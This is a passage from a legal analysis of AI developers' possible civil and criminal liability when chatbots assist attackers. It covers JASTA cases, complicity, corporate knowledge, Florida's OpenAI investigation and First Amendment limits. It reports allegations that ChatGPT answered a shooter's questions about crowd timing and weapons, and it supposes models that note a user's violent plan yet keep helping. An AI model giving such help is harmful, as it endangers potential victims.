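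| State of mind | Knew that Welch was breaking the law | Staff have usually not seen the conversation |
| Duration | About five years | Minutes to months |

A developer differs from Hamilton most clearly in its relationship to the attacker and its state of mind. Both factors were central when the Supreme Court first applied JASTA to technology companies.

### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. American relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their sites to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and had done too little to stop it. They also alleged that the sites' recommendation algorithms had brought the group's material to new audiences. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the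 Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, even if true, did not amount to aiding and abetting.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the core of aiding and abetting is "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The help must be both knowing and substantial, but a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Thomas held that the companies must have aided the attack that injured the plaintiffs, rejecting their argument that helping the Islamic State in general was enough.

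The companies had built their sites and opened them to almost everyone. Thomas compared this to providing telephone or e-mail service, which criminals also use. The plaintiffs argued that the recommendation algorithms went further by actively showing Islamic State videos to people likely to be interested. Thomas considered the algorithms "agnostic" about content, because they matched Islamic State videos with viewers in the same way as any other videos. Once the system was running, the companies mostly stood back. He therefore treated the recommendations as part of a passive service, and concluded that the plaintiffs were really complaining that the companies had failed to remove the group.

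The law rarely treats inaction as aiding and abetting. A bystander who sees a robbery and doesn't call the police is not the robber's accomplice. Thomas found no legal duty that required the companies to remove terrorists, and added that even if there were one, inaction so distant from the attack would not have been substantial help. He also objected that the plaintiffs' theory would have made the companies liable for every Islamic State attack anywhere, since nothing connected their services to the Reina attack in particular.

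The Court also indicated which facts might have changed the result. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the gunman ever used the sites, or that the Islamic State used them to plan the attack. They also had not alleged that the companies gave the group special treatment or chose to promote it. Thomas wrote that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service "in an unusual way" or sold dangerous goods to a terrorist group. Plaintiffs might also need less proof of knowledge if a company's help was more direct and active. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, issued the same day, the Court relied on *Taamneh* to avoid deciding whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

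### A warned bank and a bribed ministry

Since *Taamneh*, judges have weighed the link between the help and the attack against the defendant's culpability, which depends on how much the defendant knew and how substantial its help was. The weaker the link, the more culpability the plaintiffs must show. Without a clear link, they must show help so pervasive that the defendant was nearly the terrorists' partner.

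*Ashley*, which some databases list as *Wildman*, involved Americans killed or injured in Afghanistan. The claim most relevant to AI developers was against Standard Chartered, which provided banking services to two Pakistani fertilizer companies. About one percent of the companies' fertilizer reached insurgents, who used it in around 80 percent of their improvised bombs. In January 2013 an American general allegedly met the bank's executives in New York, told them about the bombs and urged them to stop serving the companies, but the bank continued to do so.

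The Second Circuit agreed that, after the meeting, the bank was generally aware of its role in the bombings, but upheld the dismissal of the suit. Standard Chartered provided ordinary services to lawful businesses, several steps removed from anyone who made bombs. Because this link was so weak, the plaintiffs needed to show that the bank was consciously trying to help the bombers, and continuing its normal services showed only indifference. The court contrasted this with the earlier case *Kaplan v. Lebanese Canadian Bank*, in which a bank had allegedly let customers linked to Hezbollah deposit large sums of cash without disclosing the source. It also suggested that the plaintiffs' claim would have been much stronger if Standard Chartered routinely dropped customers at the military's request but had refused to drop these two.

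The plaintiffs in *Atchley* alleged a much closer relationship between the defendants and the attackers. American service members and civilians whom Jaysh al-Mahdi attacked in Iraq, along with their families, sued drug and medical device companies that had sold goods to the Iraqi Health Ministry while the militia controlled it. The companies allegedly paid the militia bribes, typically worth 20 percent of a contract, and supplied free drugs that it could sell on the black market. Pfizer allegedly handed over $3.7 million worth of a hemophilia drug in a single 2006 transaction. The appeals court in Washington allowed the suit in 2022. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case under *Taamneh*, and the appeals court allowed the suit again in January 2026.

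Pillard acknowledged that the plaintiffs could not trace any payment to a particular attack. But the payments and attacks matched in time and place, which linked the companies' alleged help to a limited set of attacks rather than to everything the militia did. Because the link was still indirect, she required strong evidence of culpability. The companies' agents had allegedly signed contracts at ministry headquarters, surrounded by armed fighters and "Death to America" slogans, while press and government reports described how the militia used the money. The plaintiffs survived the motion to dismiss because they alleged both that the companies knew how the militia would use their help and that they had dealt with it in an unusual and illegal way, through bribes and secret shipments.

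The decision also requires a defendant to know at least that the terrorist organization it helps will use that help for further attacks, or that the help will make them materially more likely. Knowing only that the help is going to such an organization is not enough. The defendant need not want the attacks to happen.

AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to hear the case on behalf of all the defendants. It argues that the companies are liable only if they intended to help the attacks succeed. It also says that they supplied medicine to a US-backed ministry at the American government's request, and that such discounts and commissions were standard there. Finally, it claims that Pillard's opinion conflicts with *Ashley*. Pillard accepted that victims need not trace particular dollars because money is interchangeable, while the court in *Ashley* refused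 to hold banks liable on that basis.

Fisch and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the facts, although they think the Washington court may be more receptive to claims without a direct link. That seems right, since Standard Chartered's customers sold fertilizer to farmers, whereas the drug companies allegedly bribed the terrorists themselves. On November 9, 2026, the Supreme Court asked the Trump administration for its views on the drug companies' case, according to Claims Journal's *Terror Suit Against Drugmakers Draws US Supreme Court Inquiry* (2026). If the Court takes the case and requires intent, most suits against developers of general-purpose chatbots would have little chance.

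### Binance and the flagged accounts

A chatbot developer resembles a cryptocurrency exchange more than a company that bribes a militia, because the developer and the exchange both run automated services for millions of customers and receive warnings about particular accounts. In 2023 the exchange Binance agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion to settle criminal charges over its dealings with US customers and its compliance failures. Victims of terrorist attacks, including Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, have since sued Binance in several American courts.

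In March 2026, a federal court in New York dismissed one of these suits, *Troell v. Binance*, because the plaintiffs had not shown a definable link between Binance's conduct and the attacks. The court let them amend their complaint. Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit’s Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend since *Ashley*.

A second dismissal came in May 2026, in *Atzili v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The plaintiffs, including people whom Hamas had taken hostage, alleged that Binance had been warned repeatedly. In 2019 a contractor had reported transactions linked to Hamas. In 2020, after a contractor flagged accounts linked to Hamas and the Islamic State, Binance's head of compliance allegedly told staff to check whether the customer was a VIP and, if so, to let him withdraw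 his money and leave. Between 2021 and 2023 Israeli authorities issued at least nine orders seizing funds in accounts affiliated with terrorist groups.

The court held that all this showed only general knowledge that terrorists were using the exchange. Binance had given some customers special treatment, but chose them for trading volume, not for any connection to Hamas. The plaintiffs also had not linked any particular transaction to the October 7 attacks. Another New York judge had allowed similar claims in *Raanan v. Binance* in February 2025. The Washington court distinguished that case partly because its plaintiffs had alleged more, including about $60 million in transactions by Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2026 the *Raanan* court let Binance renew its motion to dismiss in light of *Ashley*.

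The *Atzili* plaintiffs also argued that Binance had itself committed international terrorism by providing material support. A claim of primary liability like this one does not have to meet JASTA's requirements for aiding and abetting, but the defendant's own conduct must be violent or dangerous to human life and must appear intended to coerce civilians or a government. The court held that failing to enforce stricter controls was not violent or dangerous in the statute's sense. Judges disagree about whether donating money directly to a terrorist group can qualify. A developer that knowingly designed weapons for such a group might face a serious primary claim, but one that merely ran a chatbot probably would not.

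### Guns and internet connections

The Supreme Court also considered general-purpose products in a case outside terrorism law, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gunmakers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers who armed the cartels, yet kept supplying those dealers through wholesalers. A federal statute protects gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, but not if they aid and abet violations of gun laws. The Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the gunmakers' failure to police dealers showed indifference rather than assistance. She also found no assistance in their failure to make serial numbers harder to remove, which federal law did not require.

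By this reasoning, leaving a safeguard out of a chatbot would rarely amount to aiding and abetting, although it might be negligent. Kagan contrasted the gunmakers with the pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy had offered a doctor discounts on enormous orders of morphine, even though officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. A developer that gave discounts to a customer it knew was planning attacks would look more like the pharmacy than like Smith & Wesson.

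In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated notices that someone was using their connections to pirate music, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. Plaintiffs can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. A service with substantial lawful uses does not count as tailored, and knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough to show intent.

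*Cox* is a copyright case, so it applies to terrorism claims only by analogy, and JASTA's own wording requires that the defendant "knowingly" helped. Still, a judge who followed *Cox* would probably reject most claims against general-purpose chatbots, because they have many lawful uses and their developers train them to refuse violent requests.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to inducement and tailoring. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis, but concluded that the record companies had not shown the intent it requires. The difference could matter for a developer whose staff read a customer's attack plan and kept answering his questions. The developer could argue under the majority's test that it had neither encouraged the attack nor built its model for violence, but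 a court using Sotomayor's approach could infer from the developer's conduct that it meant to help.

### The same service, a different answer

A model developer offers the same service to everyone, but its model writes a new answer for each user. A defendant would emphasize that the same automated process handles every request, much as a recommendation algorithm chooses different videos for different people. It would add that nobody at the company decided to help the attacker and that the company's rules prohibited his request. In *Atzili*, the court looked for special treatment of Hamas. A chatbot gives an attacker no special treatment if it would have given a novelist the same answer to the same words.

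Plaintiffs would emphasize the chatbot's answer. *Taamneh* failed partly because nothing showed that the gunman had used the defendants' sites, whereas a chat log can record an attacker describing his target and receiving advice. The social media companies also distributed videos that the Islamic State had made, but a chatbot's developer supplies the text itself, which is hard to describe as standing by. A chatbot can advise a bomber directly, while a telephone company might connect him to an adviser. A model that adapts its advice to a stated plan is also not agnostic in quite the way the Court meant, because the plan determines what the model writes.

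This argument is strong on nexus and, if the advice was detailed and useful, on how substantial the help was. It would be weaker on substantiality if the model only repeated information from a public library. Knowledge would be harder to prove. A close nexus can compensate for weaker evidence of culpability, but the statute still requires defendants to have acted "knowingly." Even Judge Pillard, whose decision favored the plaintiffs, required defendants to know that their help would serve further attacks or make them materially more likely. If no employee saw the conversation, plaintiffs would have to persuade a court to treat the information the model processed as the company's knowledge. No court appears to have done so in an ATA case.

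The drug companies' "tailored" help mattered in *Atchley* because it showed what they knew and chose to do. Their agents had negotiated the sales contracts with people whom they allegedly knew to be terrorists. Plaintiffs might argue that the companies lost because their help was tailored, and that a chatbot's answers are more tailored than any sales contract. But a chatbot tailors a recipe or a cover letter just as closely, so its ability to adapt shows little about what the developer knew of a particular user.

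### Suing in the four cases

The four standard cases do not specify who is suing. In this section, we assume that a designated organization planned each attack and that an American was among the victims, because there is no aiding and abetting claim under the ATA without those facts.

In the *unknown user* case, the model's help is closely linked to the attack, but there is almost no evidence that the developer knew of the plan. The user may have told the model exactly what he planned, while the developer's staff knew only that some customers were dangerous. Under both *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, such general knowledge is insufficient. Plaintiffs could argue that the detailed, direct help makes up for the lack of specific knowledge, and a judge might let them seek internal records, but dismissal is more likely.

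In the *flagged user* case, the developer banned the account, which is the opposite of special treatment. Its failure to call the police resembles the bystander's inaction that *Taamneh* excused. As with a prosecution under section 2339A, the claim becomes much stronger if reviewers read a concrete plan and left the account open. Standard Chartered escaped liability despite a general's warning, but it was several steps removed from the bombs, whereas the developer would have been helping the attacker directly.

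A developer's enforcement policy could also become evidence. Under the reasoning in *Ashley*, a company that normally bans users who plan violence but makes an exception for one may be giving him special treatment. The developer could cite *Atzili* and argue that it kept him because he was a valuable customer. That defense would be weaker for a developer that had read his attack plan than it was for Binance, whose VIP program was unrelated to terrorism.

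The *purpose-built model* provides the best evidence of culpability. A developer that trains a model to plan attacks and advertises it to extremists has both encouraged violence and tailored its product to that use, so its conduct would meet even the strict test in *Cox*. If a designated group then used the model to plan an attack, the victims would have a strong claim. But they would have no claim under JASTA if the attacker was an American acting alone, however openly the developer had advertised the model for killing. The assumption that a designated organization planned the attack matters most in this case, because the model's main buyers may be extremists with no ties to such an organization.

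The *known organization* case is the strongest for prosecutors under section 2339B, but it can be weak for victims. If a developer knowingly let Hezbollah use a chatbot only to translate letters, someone injured in a Hezbollah bombing would probably lose a JASTA suit, because JASTA requires help with the attack, not just help to the organization. The victim would need to show that Hezbollah used the model to prepare the bombing, or that the developer helped Hezbollah so extensively that it almost became a partner in the group's violence.

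*Atchley* may offer a middle route. Suppose a developer's staff knew that one branch of the organization was using the model to plan attacks in a particular country, and helped that branch hide its account from the company's sanctions checks. Victims of those attacks could argue that the developer had knowingly supported a limited set of attacks in an unusual way, even if they could not link each answer to a particular bomb. Their evidence might come from the government. Fisch and colleagues note that ATA suits often arise from official investigations, so a developer that settled a sanctions case over the account could then face a suit from the victims.

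## Criminal complicity and whose knowledge counts

Every state punishes people who help others commit crimes, including ordinary murder, and federal law does the same for federal crimes. Lawyers call this complicity. Prosecutors could use it to charge a developer even when a case involves no foreign terrorist organization or crime on a federal list. Florida is investigating whether OpenAI is guilty of complicity.

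### The Florida investigation

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. According to WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT how many victims it takes to get into the media and when the student union would be busiest. His last question was about his shotgun's safety mechanism. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) reports investigators' claims that he also asked which weapon and ammunition would suit the attack and that the chatbot answered.

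Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on April 21, 2026, two weeks after revealing a broader inquiry into the company. He conceded he was "venturing into uncharted territory", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026). He later added the killings of two University of South Florida students to the investigation because the man accused of killing them had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

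Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI rests on the state's statute on principals to a crime. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* summarizes the statute as making anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as responsible as the perpetrator, if someone commits or attempts the crime. A burglar's lookout, for example, is guilty of burglary. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's conclusion that if ChatGPT were a person, prosecutors would charge it as "a principal in first-degree murder".

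Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. They also demanded organizational charts and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the FSU shooting. The published list of demands includes no technical records of how the model works. The prosecutors seem to be looking for people and for what the company had told them to do. Uthmeier said he would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Who knew what and who designed what could matter to a complicity charge, but who should have done what is a question of negligence, which isn't enough for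 one.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. It said the chatbot had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. In a victim's civil suit, OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

As of early December 2026, Florida appears to have charged neither OpenAI nor any of its employees. The state is pursuing a separate civil suit against the company. Ikner's trial has moved from October to June 8, 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Prosecutors can charge an accomplice before convicting the perpetrator, but they would have to prove the perpetrator's crime at the accomplice's trial.

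### "If it were a person"

Uthmeier's argument begins with an imaginary human who gives Ikner the same answers and is guilty of murder. Whether that person would be guilty depends on what he knew and intended. A classmate who, unaware of any plan, mentions that the student union is busiest at lunchtime has helped the gunman but committed no crime. If a friend hears Ikner ask how many victims it takes to make the news and then tells him when the building will be full, a jury could infer that the friend wanted the attack to happen. Sheppard, in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, finds it easy to see how the answers would make a human an accomplice. That is plausible for the friend but not for the classmate, though both may have used the same words.

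Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", along with some act or word of help. Federal law also requires intent for aiding and abetting, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Uthmeier's imaginary person would be guilty only if he had that intent, and the chat log can't show that anyone at OpenAI had it.

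The log is better evidence of the act. Complicity requires no minimum amount of help, and it doesn't matter that the help was available elsewhere. Someone who reads a burglar an address from the telephone book has still helped him. OpenAI's point about public sources is therefore a weak answer to the charge that it helped, though it supports the company's claim that it meant no harm.

The argument also depends on treating ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own conduct. That is probably right for a hosted model, which runs on servers the company controls. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares and rejected the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate entity. But the case concerned negligent misrepresentation, which requires only carelessness, so the tribunal did not have to find that anyone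 at Air Canada meant to mislead the passenger.

Uthmeier's comparison fails on the question of intention. If the imagined friend is guilty, it is because he both gave the help and wanted the killing. A chatbot's help comes from the model, and criminal law doesn't recognize a model as having intentions. Ramsden and Loring explain that courts would look to the human developer's intentions instead. An employee who had never heard of Ikner could hardly have wanted his attack to succeed.

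### How a company comes to know something

A company has no mind either, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge and intent to it. Under federal law, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit on the job and for its benefit. That rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which a railroad's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favored shippers. A company rule against the conduct isn't necessarily a defense. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld a hotel company's conviction for a purchasing agent's role in a boycott, although his superiors had told him not to take part.

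Under the federal rule, a junior reviewer's knowledge of an attack plan could be attributed to OpenAI. Some states make it harder to convict a company. Under the Model Penal Code, a company would generally be guilty of a serious crime such as murder only if its board or a senior manager authorized, carried out or recklessly tolerated the offense. In a state with that rule, OpenAI's liability could depend heavily on whether the reviewer had told her boss.

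When no single employee knows enough to make a company liable, a court may combine what several employees know under the doctrine of collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the bank's conviction.

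Other judges distrust combining employees' knowledge to establish what a company knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar jury instruction. The court objected that plaintiffs could prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never spoken to each other.

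The disagreement matters for an organization like an AI company. Suppose a reviewer bans a user who has described a planned shooting. A month later, an employee in the payments department notices that a new account uses the banned user's card, but doesn't know why the company banned him. The company knows that a would-be gunman is back only if a court pools what the two know, because neither of them knows it alone.

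Pooling what employees knew would still establish only the company's knowledge. Judges have been much less willing to combine several employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty purpose, so even a court that followed *Bank of New England* might not find the company complicit.

Willful blindness is the other substitute for direct knowledge. A company with a backlog of unread alerts isn't willfully blind if it merely hired too few reviewers. But suppose managers checked a sample, found that nearly every alert above a certain score came from someone planning real violence, and then told staff to stop opening those alerts. The managers would believe that each of those alerts was probably genuine, and would have deliberately avoided finding out. A prosecutor could argue that they were willfully blind about each user in the group, even though they couldn't name any of them.

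### Flags that nobody reads

Most of what a developer's systems detect never reaches a person. Suppose software flags a conversation as violent, no reviewer opens it, and the user carries out an attack. A prosecutor would argue that the company had the information in its own files and had built the system to find such people. The defense would compare the flag to an unopened letter, whose recipient may be careless but doesn't know what it says.

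The defense has the stronger argument here under existing law. Companies acquire knowledge through their agents, and the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. A flag is also often weak evidence. If only one flagged conversation in a thousand came from a real attacker, even a reviewer who saw nothing but the flag would have only a faint suspicion, well short of knowledge.

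The position might change if the company acted on the flag. If the software labels a user a likely attacker, automatically blocks one of his questions and goes on answering the rest, the company has set up a system that treats the label as reliable enough to refuse him some help but not all of it. That doesn't show that a person knew about him, but it makes the people who wrote the policy important witnesses, because they decided in advance what would happen to users with that label. Ramsden and Loring argue that automation doesn't necessarily defeat a claim of knowing help where the relevant knowledge existed "at the design or policy level". However, complicity concerns a particular crime, and designers usually know about types of users.

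A model's own inference about a user is more troubling evidence. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote that a user seemed to be planning a shooting and then gave a helpful answer, the same system would have produced both the warning and the help. Just Security suggests that as companies give AI agents the work of employees, prosecutors may try to extend *New York Central* to those agents by asking whether the software acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit.

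That extension would require a court to decide that generated text is a belief and that the belief belongs to the company. Oddly, a company with hundreds of millions of users would also count as knowing whatever its models had inferred about each of them, and a model that drew better inferences would make its developer guiltier. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, raised a related worry about the Florida investigation when he asked WUFT how far people want AI tools "making guesses" about whether they might commit crimes.

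A court could use the model's reasoning only as proof that the company was able to detect the danger. That would help show negligence or recklessness without attributing a mind to software. No American court appears to have decided whether an unread flag or a model's inference counts as a company's knowledge in a criminal case.

### From knowledge to purpose

Even proven knowledge may not be enough to make someone an accomplice. The Supreme Court said in *Rosemond* that a person who actively participates in a crime, knowing its scope and character, intends that crime. But in a footnote, the Court expressed no view on whether a gun dealer who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used" could be an accomplice. A developer that knowingly kept serving an attacker would probably argue that it is like that dealer.

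In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court considered the owner of a telephone answering service who knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court refused to infer from this knowledge that he had conspired with them. It looked for signs that he intended to further their crimes, such as inflated prices, a service with no lawful use, or an unusual share of business from criminals. But it added that knowledge alone might suffice for grave crimes, as when a seller of gasoline knows that the buyer is making Molotov cocktails for terrorism. If other courts accepted that reasoning, a developer that knew of a planned massacre and let its model keep answering questions about it could be guilty even if it did not intend the killings.

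The prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx show what evidence prosecutors otherwise need. Federal prosecutors charged Backpage's officers under the Travel Act, which required proof that they intended to promote or facilitate prostitution. The company had allegedly edited advertisements, coached customers, capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and rejected safeguards the center recommended. It had also pursued Craigslist's business when that competitor closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues.

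FedEx allegedly kept shipping for some illegal online pharmacies despite the official warnings, even after the owners had been arrested. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended anyone to distribute drugs illegally. He asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt regularly with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy. The government then dropped the case without explaining why.

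Just Security's three signs of purpose (detailed help, mainly criminal beneficiaries and a business strategy built around them) each work differently for a chatbot.

Detail was strong evidence against Backpage because an employee has to read an advertisement before rewriting it, whereas a chatbot can write a detailed answer that no employee reads. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) identifies a closer parallel in training, when people score a model's answers to make it more useful. If a company told employees to reward helpful answers to every request, and an employee rewarded good advice on committing a crime, that employee, as the company's agent, would knowingly have improved the model for that purpose. According to the paper, this is the most likely route to liability for aiding and abetting, and knowing in general that a model gives dangerous advice is probably not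 enough.

The share of criminal beneficiaries depends on whether a prosecutor counts users of the whole product or of a single feature. Attackers are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, much as illegal pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business, but they might be a large fraction of the users of one feature, such as a setting that switched off refusals about weapons. A prosecutor would look for a feature like Backpage's coaching, which was useful only to people selling something illegal.

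Internal messages would provide evidence of business strategy. A developer that weakened its safeguards to attract more customers in general has made a commercial choice, perhaps a reckless one. But if a developer limited referrals to the police because violent users were profitable, it would resemble Backpage, which capped its reports.

### Recklessness instead of complicity

A prosecutor who can't prove purpose can instead charge the company with a crime of its own. Legal experts told the news agency AFP that recklessness or negligence would be the most plausible charges in the Florida case, and that such offenses are often misdemeanors. Manslaughter by "culpable negligence" is a felony in Florida, however, though the term means something close to recklessness and far worse than an ordinary mistake.

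The Ford Pinto trial shows how hard such a case can be to prove even when the defect is physical. Indiana's reckless homicide law had only just begun to apply to companies, so the state had to prove that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair the cars during the roughly six weeks before the crash. The judge also kept many of Ford's internal documents from the jury, which acquitted the company.

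Arizona prosecutors didn't charge Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. They found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. In both cases the product directly caused the deaths. OpenAI could also argue that Ikner's decision to shoot, not ChatGPT's answers, caused the deaths.

A recklessness case would depend heavily on the company's internal documents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that liability without documents showing the company recognized the risk was possible in theory but difficult in practice. The documents Florida subpoenaed could provide that evidence. Ramsden and Loring draw a comparison with a New Mexico civil case in which a jury found Meta liable on evidence that it kept the same designs after repeated warnings about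 specific harms to children.

### The flagged user and the purpose-built model

In the case of the *flagged user*, much depends on timing. The Tumbler Ridge attack happened in Canada, but its facts are a useful test of American law. According to Michigan Public, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the account alarmed OpenAI's staff enough that they considered calling the police, but the company decided not to. OpenAI's ban on the account suggests that it didn't want the attack to happen, and its silence wasn't an act of help unless some law required it to speak.

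If the model helped the user before the ban, the reviewers learned of it too late to have intended that help. As with the federal statutes, a charge over later help would be realistic only if someone recognized the user, understood the plan and let the answers continue. Even then, prosecutors would have to rely on *Lauria*'s suggestion about grave crimes or find some sign that the company wanted to keep the customer despite the plan.

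Intent is much easier to prove with a purpose-built model, because all three of Just Security's signs are present. State complicity law also applies when the buyer falls outside the federal terrorism laws. For example, an American who acts alone and kills someone with a gun commits murder, even though he has no designated organization behind him and may not have committed any crime listed in section 2339A.

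The developer could still escape liability if nobody used the model for a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the traditional rule that an accessory is liable only if the crime goes ahead, with an exception for encouragement. Florida's principal statute likewise requires a completed or attempted crime. Prosecutors would also have to connect the developer's general enthusiasm for violence to the particular murder, ideally through messages with the killer. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* notes that a third party who adapts a company's model for explicitly harmful purposes could meet the standard, if prosecutors prove intent.

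On the public facts, the Florida State University shooting is much closer to the *unknown user* than to the other case, though it matches neither, because nothing published shows that any employee had read Ikner's conversations before he acted. Florida's best strategy would be to use the chat log to prove that ChatGPT helped him, and internal documents to prove that managers knew ChatGPT answered such sequences of questions, had a workable fix and delayed it to protect growth. That evidence would support a manslaughter charge better than a murder charge. It would also identify a human decision to blame, as in the corporate prosecutions of Volkswagen and Purdue Pharma.

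The case against prosecution is stronger for now. A murder charge would require that someone at OpenAI intended a killing that apparently nobody there knew about, and a manslaughter charge would require treating the imperfect safeguards of a widely used product as flagrant disregard for life. Federal prosecutors have also signaled restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" without criminal intent generally shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, and his policy doesn't bind Florida, but the principle would apply equally to a general-purpose chatbot.

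### A new corporate crime

On September 8, 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law under which companies that own, control or distribute an AI system would face criminal penalties if the system participated in a crime, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The companies covered would include those with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and a court-appointed monitor. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that a court might suspend a company's business in the state.

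The proposal suggests that Uthmeier doubts whether existing law is enough. If the principal statute clearly made OpenAI guilty of murder, Florida would have less need for a separate offense. A more charitable explanation is that he mainly wants different penalties. He acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company" (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). A monitor could force changes that a fine would not.

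Which explanation is right depends on what a company would have to know or intend, which his office didn't say. If the legislature required intent to help the crime, the law would add new penalties but catch few new defendants. If it required only recklessness, prosecutors could pursue a company that ignored serious warnings, without having to prove that it wanted anyone to die. If it required no mental state at all, a developer could be guilty because of one bad answer that its staff had tried to prevent.

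Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that regulation by Congress and the Trump administration would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecutions. Florida's legislature isn't due to meet in regular session until March 2027. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so any crime the legislature creates then could not apply to OpenAI's conduct before the 2025 shooting. Uthmeier's current investigation therefore has to rely on existing criminal laws.

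## Incitement and criminal instruction as speech

The First Amendment limits how far any criminal law can punish people for the words they supply, and it limits civil suits in the same way. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free speech group FIRE, explains that the Supreme Court treated an award of damages for speech as an exercise of state power in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A developer can therefore raise the First Amendment as a defense against both criminal charges and suits by victims' families.

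Speech that urges people to commit a crime is advocacy, and the Constitution protects it unless it amounts to incitement. Criminal instruction is speech that tells people how to commit a crime, whether or not it urges them to. Operational help from a chatbot is mostly instruction, but a defendant's lawyers would usually start with incitement because the Supreme Court's test for it is strict and well settled.

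### Urging violence

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally in Ohio. He said on camera that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

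The test requires direction, imminence and likelihood. The Court applied these elements strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly that the demonstrators would take the street later, or again. The Court overturned his conviction for disorderly conduct because he had not addressed any particular person or group and had, at worst, advocated illegal action at some indefinite future time.

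*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) held that a state can punish threats if the speaker was reckless about how the recipient would take them. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, some of which frightened her badly. Justice Elena Kagan contrasted threats with incitement, which requires intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge", in both civil and criminal cases. The standard is higher for incitement because a call to disorder can closely resemble legitimate political protest, and a lower standard would deter protesters from speaking.

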